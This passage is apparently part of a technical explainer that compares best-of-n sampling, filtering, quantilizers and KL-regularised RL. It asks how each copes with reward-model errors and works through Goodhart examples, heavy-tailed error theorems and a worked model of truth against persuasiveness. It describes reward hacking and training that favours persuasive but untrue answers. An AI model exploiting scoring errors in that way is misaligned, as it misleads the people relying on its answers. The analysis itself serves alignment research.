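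Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the tilt from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

ln(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they show that no faster rate is possible in general. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2λ)), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 nats, this bound requires 28 draws at λ = 1, about 3,700 at λ = 0.2 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1.

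Like best-of-n, this method can make an output at most n times as likely as before, so approximating a strong tilt takes many draws. In the Gaussian example, the tilt with the same KL divergence as best-of-100 has λ = 0.37, and V is about 1,380. The bound then guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 nats only after about 13,000 draws. Fewer may be enough, but this is 130 times as many as best-of-100 uses to get 93% of the gain at the same KL divergence from the base model.

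*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples. Numerically, it is so close to the optimal tilt that the difference doesn't matter in practice. But the user still keeps the top-scoring draw, so this method too depends only on the order of the scores and can't match the tilt for every score.

### A comparison on real samples

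Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-n and the tilt to the same real responses. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They scored the responses with proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the "gold" scores. For best-of-n, they varied n up to 8,192. To approximate the tilt, they weighted each response in proportion to exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy's score, and took the weighted average of the gold scores.

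For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that each method reached at any strength of steering. They then tested whether this peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With noise-free comparisons, the formula explained almost the same share of the variation for both methods:

| Proxy size | Best-of-n | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99.2% | 99.1% |
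| 1.7 billion | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 4 billion | 97.2% | 97.0% |

With noise added to the comparisons for the two smaller proxies, the fits were slightly worse, at about 95% to 96%, but still similar for both methods.

The same law describes how more preference data helps each method. This doesn't show that the distributions agree, because the fits cover only peak gold scores, and two methods can reach similar peaks with different outputs. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policy. Their tilt is an idealised RL result, and it can't include outputs missing from the pool.

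They also checked how close real scores are to a Gaussian. On four prompts that they examined in detail, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A Gaussian has skewness 0, and the exponential pattern that makes best-of-n and the tilt identical has skewness −2. The two methods may therefore be somewhat closer on such prompts than in the Gaussian calculation. However, four prompts are a small sample, and skewness is a poor guide to the extreme top of the distribution.

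### Uneven KL divergence across prompts

Even if each prompt had a value of λ that made the two methods match exactly, they could still differ overall. Best-of-n moves about equally far from the reference model on every prompt, while RL with a single λ moves further on some prompts than on others, which raises its average score.

Suppose half the prompts have Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half have Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table compares best-of-100 with the RL optimum at λ = 0.42, which has the same average KL divergence. Gains are in score points.

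| | Narrow prompts | Wide prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100, KL (nats) | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| RL optimum, KL (nats) | 0.72 | 6.51 | 3.62 |
| Best-of-100, gain | 1.25 | 3.76 | 2.51 |
| RL optimum, gain | 0.60 | 5.41 | 3.01 |

RL's average gain is 0.50 points higher, mostly because of the uneven allocation. A separate tilt for each prompt, with the KL divergence fixed at 3.62 nats, would gain 2.69 points on average. On the narrow prompts, however, the RL optimum gains less than half as much as best-of-100.

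Shlegeris acknowledged this difference in the 2022 discussion, but saw no reason to expect worse Goodhart problems from either method. Which allocation is better depends on whether a point of score means the same on every prompt. If the score is the number of tests a program passes, it makes sense to steer hardest on the prompts where steering can gain the most passed tests. If the score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons within each prompt, there is less reason to trust differences between prompts in how widely scores vary. Scores may vary more on some prompts because the outputs differ more in quality, or because the model's errors are larger there.

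Either method can be adjusted to match how the other allocates KL divergence across prompts. In the example, a user of best-of-n could draw four or five outputs on narrow prompts and about 1,800 on wide ones. This would reproduce RL's KL divergences but not its exact distributions. The user would also have to know the spread of scores beforehand or estimate it from a first batch. A developer using RL could divide each prompt's scores by their standard deviation before training. With Gaussian scores, the optimum would then have the same KL divergence on every prompt.

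## What happens when the score has large errors

A single large scoring error can do much more damage under the tilt than under best-of-n, because the tilt depends on the size of the scores and not just their order.

### One faulty sentence in a million

Lawrence Chan gave an example in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's post. Suppose the base model can produce a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one faulty sentence with a score of 100,000, all equally likely.

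A filter that accepts scores above 99 passes about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the faulty one, so it returns the faulty one about once in 10,000 times. Best-of-100 returns the faulty one whenever it is among the 100 draws, which also happens about once in 10,000 times. With either method, the ordinary sentences the user receives have an average score of at least 99.

The tilt gives the faulty sentence a weight of exp(100,000/λ). When λ is large, the ordinary sentences together have a weight of about a million.

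| λ | Share of the faulty sentence | Mean score of the ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 50.04 |
| 10,840 | 1% | 50.08 |
| 7,235 | 50% | 50.12 |
| 5,430 | 99% | 50.15 |

To keep the probability of the faulty sentence below 1%, λ must exceed about 10,800, but the tilt then barely reweights the ordinary sentences. Raising the average score among the ordinary sentences to 99 requires λ = 1, and the tilt then returns the faulty sentence almost every time. Chan concluded that choosing a suitable penalty here is very tricky, if it is possible at all.

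A limit on KL divergence offers little protection either. A policy that always returns the faulty sentence has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,001), or 13.8 nats, well below the 30 that Chan said RL regularly reaches. Even if the limit is 3.6 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-100, the policy with the highest expected score returns the faulty sentence 31% of the time.

The difference disappears if the developer clips the scores at 100 before training. At λ = 1, the tilt then returns the faulty sentence about once in 10,000 samples and gives the ordinary sentences an average of 99, as best-of-100 does. Training on the logarithm of the score rank also works, because the tilt then equals the best-of-n distribution. The problem therefore comes from training on raw scores, which a developer can avoid while still using RL.

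The example also describes the optimum, which training may not find. A run that samples 100,000 sentences from the base model has about a 10% chance of drawing the faulty one, and training can't reinforce a sentence it never draws.

In the discussion, Shlegeris held that nobody can tell which method is more affected by Goodhart's law at a given score without further assumptions about how score and true quality vary together, some of which later work has supplied.

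### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the sum of true quality V and an error X. Its results depend on whether the distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

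The main theorem covers base models whose proxy scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean. For any chosen score and any positive KL limit, some policy has an expected proxy score above that score and a KL divergence from the base model below that limit. Such a policy can raise the total probability of all outputs scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, where c can be any positive number. This adds at least about c to the expected score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(c/(t · P)), where P is the base model's probability of exceeding t, and the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

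Suppose the base model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. Raising the share of outputs that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 points to the mean score and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence from the base model. Raising the share above 1,000,000 from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds 15 points, but adds only 0.0003 nats.

When the score's error is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no upper limit for any value of the penalty weight λ, so the tilted distribution that would maximise it doesn't exist. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero from the base model can hardly raise average quality. The proxy score can then grow without limit while true quality stays no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although it means a lack of improvement rather than a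 catastrophe in the usual sense. This part of their argument doesn't require the error X and the true quality V to be independent.

A similar theorem holds for filtering, under stronger assumptions. The error X and the true quality V must be independent, X must satisfy a slightly stricter condition than having a heavy tail, and V's tail must be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t, the threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs that pass approaches the base model's average. Nearly every output with an extremely high score got it from an extremely large error, so such a score is hardly any evidence of quality.

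The KL-regularised objective therefore fails at every λ, whereas filtering fails in the limit as the threshold rises. Few users have the resources to raise the threshold far.

Results are much better when errors are independent of quality and have light tails. The tilt's factor exp((V + X)/λ) is the product of exp(V/λ) and exp(X/λ), so with independent errors the tilt reweights quality exactly as it would if the score had no error. The error only uses up part of the KL divergence. If V is unbounded, its average grows without limit as λ shrinks. Kwa and colleagues prove the same for filtering at ever higher thresholds, provided the tail of X is lighter than any exponential. If quality and error are Gaussian with equal variance, average true quality rises by half as much as the average proxy score under either method.

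Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and without it even an unbiased proxy can fail. Kwa and colleagues construct a proxy that is unbiased at every level of quality but has errors only for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and average quality never rises more than one standard deviation above the base model's, however strict the filter. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails.

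One of those tests used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly Gaussian. Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and would raise its average score by only about 0.02. Chan's faulty sentence is far more dangerous because the base model is much more likely to write it, at one time in a million.

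These tests covered two small reward models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A score on texts of limited length cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because there are finitely many such texts. The practical question is whether very high scores occur often enough to matter.

Bounding the score removes the heavy tail but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are themselves heavy-tailed, so an agent trained on clipped profits has no incentive to account for the full size of the largest gains and losses.

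### Quantilizers

Before RLHF for language models existed, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit the harm from a bad score. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. For a language model, this is filtering outputs with a threshold set by score rank.

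MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the guarantee that a quantilizer using the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one using the top 1% has at most 100 times. The cost can be anything the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. The bound holds because a quantilizer using the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it can't raise any expected cost by more than a factor of 1/q.

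Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems in terms of a hidden, non-negative cost whose average under the base distribution is at most k. The true value of a quantilizer is then at least its expected score minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee if this is all we know about the cost.

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, which is the same kind of guarantee a quantilizer gives. Chan described best-of-n as an approximation to a quantilizer, and a commenter on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as simpler and almost as good. With Gaussian scores, best-of-100 raises the mean score by 2.51 standard deviations, and a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% raises it by 2.67. Both make any output at most 100 times as likely and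 need about 100 draws on average.

The guarantee depends on how rarely the base model produces disastrous outputs. A top-1% quantilizer makes any output at most 100 times as likely, so a disaster that the base model produces once in a million times occurs at most once in 10,000 times. If the base rate is 1%, the guarantee allows a disaster every time. Such factors multiply when an agent selects at every step, so ten steps of best-of-4 can make a sequence of actions about a million times as likely.

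Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the direction of the errors. Taylor's theorem covers scores that overrate outputs, possibly by a huge amount. If the score can underrate outputs without limit but overrate them only by a bounded amount, either plain optimisation or imitation of the base distribution has the better guarantee. If the errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

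In Carey's experiments, agents learned versions of Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball from human demonstrations and a deliberately flawed score. Quantilizers beat RL on the true score in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 1%. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, so it was a poor guide to where the method would work. The RL agents had no KL penalty towards the demonstrations, so the results aren't direct evidence about KL-regularised RL.

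### The robust-optimisation reply

Chan pointed out that KL-regularised RL is also optimal against a set of possible errors. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves a result of this kind for RL with a bonus for randomness. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) works out the set of errors for the KL penalty.

Imagine an adversary who may lower the score of each output y by an amount Δ(y), as long as the average of exp(Δ/λ) under the base model is at most 1. The adversary's best choice against a policy π is

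Δ = λ · ln(π/π0),

and the average of this under π is λ · KL(π‖π0). The KL penalty is therefore exactly the most that the adversary can take away. Maximising the penalised objective is the same as maximising the expected true score in the worst case.

The adversary can lower the score of an output with base probability p by at most λ · ln(1/p). For a one-in-a-million sentence at λ = 1, that is 13.8 points. Chan's faulty sentence has an error of nearly 100,000 points, which the adversary could produce only if λ exceeded about 7,200. The sentence's share falls below half at roughly the same λ. In Taylor's setting, the hidden cost of the same sentence can be a million times the average cost. A quantilizer therefore tolerates errors that grow in proportion to 1/p, rather than only with ln(1/p) as under the KL penalty.

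The table compares a top-1% quantilizer with a policy that has the same KL divergence as best-of-100. It shows how likely a bad output can become under each if the score is as wrong about that output as possible.

| Probability under the base model | Highest probability, top-1% quantilizer | Highest probability, 3.62 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 47% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 31% |
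| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 20% |

The quantilizer has a far stronger guarantee against rare disasters, but the tilt has the stronger guarantee when errors are common and moderate. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the overestimates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 but may depend on the score in any way. At the KL divergence of best-of-100, the tilt gains 2.69 points in score, and the robust bound guarantees that at least 1.0 of those points is real. Taylor's quantilizer theorem uses only the average overestimate, which is about 0.2 points if underestimates count as zero. Multiplied by 100, this allows a loss of 20 points, far more than the quantilizer's gain of 2.67, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here.

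The two guarantees belong to one family. The post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* considers a range of penalties on the distance from a base distribution. Penalising the KL divergence gives the tilt, and penalising the logarithm of the largest probability ratio gives a quantilizer. Chan advised protecting against the narrowest set of errors that still includes the true one. Following this advice, someone who fears a few absurd scores would limit the probability ratio, and someone who expects ordinary noise would use a KL penalty.

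### Over-optimisation by best-of-n

The factor of n limits the damage only while n is small. In Chan's example, best-of-n selects the faulty sentence 1% of the time at n = 10,000 and half the time at n = 693,000. In the 2022 discussion, Erik Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because people never filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model, and Chan agreed that best-of-e³⁰ would not clearly be safe.

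When errors are more frequent, the winner's average quality starts to fall at a much smaller n. Suppose true quality is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score equals true quality for 99% of outputs. The other 1% have huge errors that are unrelated to quality and vary so much in size that the output with the largest error always wins. The winner's average quality is then the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws multiplied by 0.99ⁿ, the chance that no draw contains an error.

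| n | Chance that an error wins | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 22 | 20% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.02 |

Quality peaks at around 22 draws, and by 500 draws the gain is almost gone. The proxy score rises throughout, so it does not show the decline.

Over-optimisation doesn't require enormous errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the proxy and true scores both lie between 0 and R, which rules out Chan's faulty sentence. They measure the proxy's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the two scores under the base model. They ask how far best-of-n's true score can fall below that of a better policy.

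The answer depends on coverage, which is how likely the base model already is to produce the better policy's outputs. Coverage is measured by C, the average number of times likelier the better policy's outputs are under that policy than under the base model. A low C means good coverage. If the base model answers correctly 10% of the time, the policy that filters out its wrong answers has C = 10.

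Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

R · C · ln(R/ε)/n + √n · ε.

The first term falls with n because more draws make it more likely that a good output is among them. The second term rises with n. Since no output becomes more than n times as likely, the mean squared error among winners is at most n · ε², so the root-mean-square error is at most √n · ε. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the shortfall grows this way, apart from logarithmic factors.

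Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can fall much further short than the best possible method. If R and C are close to 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, its shortfall can be ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. With ε = 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001.

Best-of-n does better when the largest probability ratio for any single output is small, not just the average ratio C. A well-chosen n then brings best-of-n within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. Pass-or-fail tasks meet this stricter condition whenever the base model is right reasonably often, because filtering out wrong answers makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, so the largest ratio equals the average.

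### More cautious selection

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that they call inference-time pessimism. It replaces the exponential weight of the tilt with a linear one,

π0 · max(0, (r − c)/β),

where β sets the strength of steering and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution maximises the expected score minus β times the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared difference between an output's probability ratio and 1. To sample from it, the user draws n outputs and estimates c from their scores. The user then goes through a batch of outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

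Because n no longer controls how strongly the method steers, additional draws only make the approximation more accurate. With the right β, the method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and for any fixed β the guarantee holds however large n becomes. Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no λ gives the exponential tilt this guarantee. Rejection sampling from the exponential tilt can also require about exp(R/λ) draws, compared with about R/β for the linear version.

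Chan's example shows how much the linear weight helps, although it lies outside their assumptions. With β = 10, the linear weight gives the faulty sentence a share of 1% and the ordinary sentences an average score of 85. The tilt that gives the faulty sentence the same share leaves that average at 50.08. Selection by rank does even better here, since best-of-10,000 also returns the faulty sentence 1% of the time but raises the average to 99.99.

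In one experiment, Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, and used four reward models to score the answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, with up to 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
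| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single draw. With the two strongest, pessimism had almost nothing to correct. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Many of the differences across their three tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that pass-or-fail scoring made the tasks easy for best-of-n.

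Other researchers keep the basic procedure and look for the right strength of selection. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. They state that, for any bounded true score, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem needs a further condition, because a true score that rises and falls several times with proxy rank can make average quality change direction several times too. If the true score changes direction at most once with proxy rank, the theorem holds, and a simple search can find the best n.

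The tuning method HedgeTune requires a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-n, it finds the λ at which the proxy's rank and the true score are no longer correlated among the returned outputs. Similarly, for the tilt, which is the ideal result of RL, lowering λ slightly raises true quality only if true quality and the proxy score are still positively correlated among the tilt's outputs.

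In their more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on preferences from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true quality rose and then fell as steering increased, tuning n or λ kept it at its peak. When the proxy disagreed with the true score from the start, the best setting was no steering. Tuning prevents the decline, but it requires some access to the true score and can't raise quality above what the proxy makes possible.

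Several papers try to reduce that requirement or to adapt the amount of caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) borrows from curiosity-driven exploration in RL to make best-of-n more pessimistic with a single, unchanged reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) relates the choice between bold and cautious selection to the distribution of proxy scores near their maximum. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n can still over-optimise when success is measured by win rate. It offers a variant that provably doesn't, but that may be too conservative in practice.

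## A worked model of truthfulness and persuasiveness

David Dalrymple's argument against RL in the 2022 discussion doesn't need a faulty sentence with an absurd score. It starts from a more ordinary error: people approve of answers that look right, whether or not they are. Dalrymple set it out in four steps in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's post:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, people prefer an impressive-looking confabulation to an honest "I don't know".
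2. A model that has learned to predict internet text preserves some of the correlations in that text. Raters look for features such as appearing well reasoned, and in ordinary text these go together with features that matter more, such as internal coherence.
3. RL puts pressure on the model to break these correlations, because only the features that raters look for raise the score.
4. Filtering finished outputs preserves the correlations, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the features that matter.

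Shlegeris accepted steps 1 and 2 but was unsure about steps 3 and 4. With a KL penalty, RL should end at the exponential tilt, and Shlegeris couldn't see why this reweighting would cause more "causal Goodhart" than best-of-n. This answer didn't fully satisfy Shlegeris either, because it relied on a KL penalty that seemed unprincipled. Chan replied that the penalty expresses an assumption that the base model behaves reasonably, and that best-of-n expresses the same assumption in a form that is easier to analyse.

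### Selecting outputs and changing the model

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can come apart from a goal:

- Regressional: selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the winner's true quality is lower than its score suggests.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
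- Causal: an intervention changes the relationship itself.
- Adversarial: other agents with different goals exploit the proxy.

One of their examples of causal Goodhart is a teacher who changes students' grades. Grades normally reflect learning, but raising a grade directly does not teach the student anything. In their basic model of selection, a regulator admits every state whose proxy score passes a threshold, which is the same as filtering. This can cause regressional and extremal problems, but causal Goodhart requires an intervention.

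Erik Jenner argued that changing a model's weights is an intervention. A model may have partly separate mechanisms for producing true answers and for producing highly rated ones. Training could then strengthen the mechanism for highly rated answers without strengthening the one for true answers, whereas filtering changes neither.

Jenner illustrated this with two positively correlated Gaussian variables, X and Y, where X stands for the rating and Y for truth. Someone who draws 1,000 pairs and keeps the one with the highest X will probably also get a high Y. They could instead change the distribution so that a typical draw has an X as high as the old 99.9th percentile. The effect on Y then depends on how they change it, and raising only the mean of X doesn't raise Y.

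Suppose X and Y both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-1,000 sampling then raises the mean of X to 3.24 and the mean of Y to 1.62. Raising the mean of X alone to 3.24 gives the same average rating but leaves the mean of Y at 0.

A KL penalty discourages raising X alone. Raising X by 3.24 without changing Y gives a KL divergence of 7.0 nats, because it produces many pairs with a very high X and an ordinary Y, which are extremely rare in the original distribution. The exponential tilt raises X by 3.24 and Y by 1.62, which gives a divergence of only 5.2 nats. Jenner later said that the original argument left out the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, and became much less sure of the argument.

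### Strong filtering

Jenner also doubted that steps 3 and 4 could both be true if the two methods have to reach the same score. Very strong filtering can destroy a correlation too, through extremal Goodhart.

A limit on which outputs are possible is enough to cause this. Suppose X and Y again have a correlation of 0.5, but no output can lie more than 4 units from the origin. The average Y is 0.99 for outputs with X = 2 and 1.34 for those with X = 3. It falls to 0.48 at X = 3.9, and at the highest possible X, 4, Y is always 0. Only about one draw in a million has an X above 3.9, so best-of-n reaches this region only when n is very large. As λ goes to zero, the tilt also approaches the point X = 4, Y = 0.

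Dalrymple didn't expect language models to have a limit of this shape. Dalrymple thought some answers would win the highest possible approval and also be as useful as possible, even if others won the same approval and were useless. But even if such answers exist, filtering returns top-rated answers in the proportions in which the base model writes them, so if most of the top-rated answers it writes are useless, most of the filtered answers will be too.

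Jenner suggested that could happen if the easiest answer to understand tended to be false and raters preferred it because they felt surer of their judgement. Both methods would then suffer badly, and RL's being slightly worse might not matter in practice. *Take 13*, which favours conditioning on a high rating over RL, similarly accepts that conditioning exploits raters more as the requested rating becomes more extreme.

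Rohin Shah, another commenter, expected extremal problems to be worse for conditioning than for RL. RL can change the mechanism that produces outputs, whereas conditioning can reach a high score only by sampling more extreme outputs. Shah also preferred not to treat causal and extremal Goodhart as mutually exclusive.

### Three submodules

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, turned Dalrymple's argument into a small mathematical model. It consists of three submodules:

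- A tries to produce outputs that are both true and persuasive.
- B tries to produce true outputs and has no effect on persuasiveness.
- C tries to produce persuasive outputs and has no effect on truth.

For each output, the submodules draw numbers a, b and c from independent Gaussian distributions with means μA, μB and μC and standard deviations σA, σB and σC. The weights wA, wB and wC set how much each submodule contributes. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The truth T and the persuasiveness P of the output are

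T = wA·a + wB·b,

P = wA·a + wC·c.

The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness. In the base model, truth and persuasiveness are positively correlated as long as wA is above zero, because a contributes to both.

For example, if the weights are all 1/3, μA = μB = 1, μC = 2, and the standard deviations are all 1, the base model's outputs have an average truth of 0.67 and an average persuasiveness of 1. Truth and persuasiveness each have a standard deviation of 0.47, and their correlation is 0.5.

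### Filtering for persuasiveness

Suppose we know that an output has persuasiveness p. The average is wA·μA + wC·μC, so this output exceeds the average by p − wA·μA − wC·μC. The surplus must come from a and c, since b has no effect on persuasiveness. For independent Gaussians, the expected contributions are proportional to the variances, so the share that comes from A is

wA²σA² / (wA²σA² + wC²σC²) = 1 / (1 + (wC·σC/(wA·σA))²).

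Only this share also raises truth. Adding it to the average truth gives

E[T | P = p] = wA·μA + wB·μB + (p − wA·μA − wC·μC) / (1 + (wC·σC/(wA·σA))²).

Some stored copies of Marks's comment are missing the square in the denominator. The omission makes no difference when the weights and standard deviations are equal. But if σC were 2 instead of 1, A's share of the surplus would be a fifth with the square and a third without it.

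Expected truth rises linearly with p, so choosing more persuasive outputs also raises their average truth. In the numerical example, average truth rises by half a point for each extra point of persuasiveness. Outputs with P = 2 have an average truth of 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17. About 1 output in 59 has a persuasiveness of 2 or more, and the average truth of these outputs is 1.25.

### Training the weights

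Marks then assumes that RL leaves the submodules roughly as they are and adjusts only the weights. Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average persuasiveness,

wA·μA + wC·μC.

The weights have to add up to 1, so the best policy gives all the weight to the submodule with the highest average contribution to persuasiveness. If μA is larger than μC, that submodule is A and the average truth is μA. If μC is larger, it is C and the average truth is zero.

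In the numerical example C wins, so RL reaches an average persuasiveness of 2 with a truth of 0. Filtering to the same persuasiveness gives a truth of 1.17. Dalrymple's argument predicts this result, because RL has removed the only submodule that connected persuasiveness with truth.

In the same example, filtering has a disadvantage if the developer does want persuasiveness. Marks estimates that matching the RL model takes roughly exp(μC²) draws when μC is large. If μC is 3 instead of 2, only about 1 in 4,900 base-model outputs is as persuasive as the RL model's average output. If μC is 4, only about 1 in 2.7 million is.

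### The exponential tilt in the same model

Marks's calculation has no KL penalty and lets training change only three numbers. The ideal result of KL-regularised RL is very different.

The tilt, filtering and best-of-n all preserve the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores. Among equally persuasive outputs, the distribution of truthfulness is therefore the same as in the base model.

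In this model, expected truth rises in a straight line with persuasiveness. The average truth under all three methods is therefore

0.67 + 0.5 · (average persuasiveness − 1).

With λ = 2/9, the tilt has an average persuasiveness of 2 and truthfulness of 1.17, the same as filtering. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Mean persuasiveness | Mean truth | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
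| Base model | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Filter, P of 1.81 or more | 2.00 | 1.17 | 3.14 |
| Best-of-36 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.61 |
| Tilt, λ = 2/9 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| RL on the weights, no penalty | 2.00 | 0 | infinite |

The loss of truth therefore comes from letting training change only the three weights, not from the KL-regularised objective. The tilt raises the average of a from 1 to 2.5 and the average of c from 2 to 3.5, and it leaves their variances, b and the weights unchanged. The model could represent the tilt exactly if training could shift what the submodules produce. Changing the weights can't reproduce the tilt because it scales the averages and variances together.

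Marks was at first confused about how the example could be consistent with the formula for the tilt, but also concluded that the model wasn't expressive enough to represent it. Korbak and colleagues had made the general point earlier in 2022 that the ideal distribution may lie outside the class that a language model can represent.

For other base distributions, expected truth may not be linear in persuasiveness. Both methods still leave the distribution of truth at each level of persuasiveness unchanged, but they can differ in expected truth because they spread outputs differently across those levels. Chan's faulty sentence is an extreme case.

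### A KL penalty on the weights

We can also add a KL penalty while still letting training change only the weights. The best available model is then the one closest to the tilt in KL divergence, but it may still be far from the tilt.

The table gives the best weights for several values of λ. The last column gives the average truth of an unrestricted tilt with the same average persuasiveness.

| λ | wA | wB | wC | Mean persuasiveness | Mean truth | KL from base (nats) | Mean truth, tilt |
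|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 2/9 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 5.32 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 10.83 | 1.16 |

As λ falls from a high value, the weight of B falls first, because B contributes nothing to persuasiveness, and the weight of A initially rises. At smaller values of λ, C displaces A as well. Average truth falls at every step, because in this example it equals 1 − wC.

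The KL divergence is infinite when C has all the weight. Every output then has a truth of exactly 0, and the base model gives such outputs zero probability. This sounds like strong protection, but the divergence grows very slowly on the way there. If A has a small remaining weight ε and C has the rest, the KL divergence is about

6.7 + ln(1/ε).

Making ε ten times smaller raises the KL divergence by only another 2.3 nats. The average persuasiveness is 2 − ε, so for small λ the optimal ε is about λ. At λ = 0.01 the exact value is 0.012. A small penalty therefore stops training just short of the corner, and almost all the truthfulness is still lost, as Marks expected.

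These numbers also help to assess a later reply by Dalrymple, who had thought that the KL penalty in RLHF was only the part of PPO that limits each update. Learning that RLHF also penalises moving away from the base model improved Dalrymple's view of it only slightly. Dalrymple argued that a very small λ would give no protection, a very large one would stop the model from responding to feedback, and values in between would trade helpfulness against causal Goodhart. The table supports this for training restricted to the weights, but the ideal tilt has no such trade-off in this model, because lowering λ raises truth and persuasiveness together.

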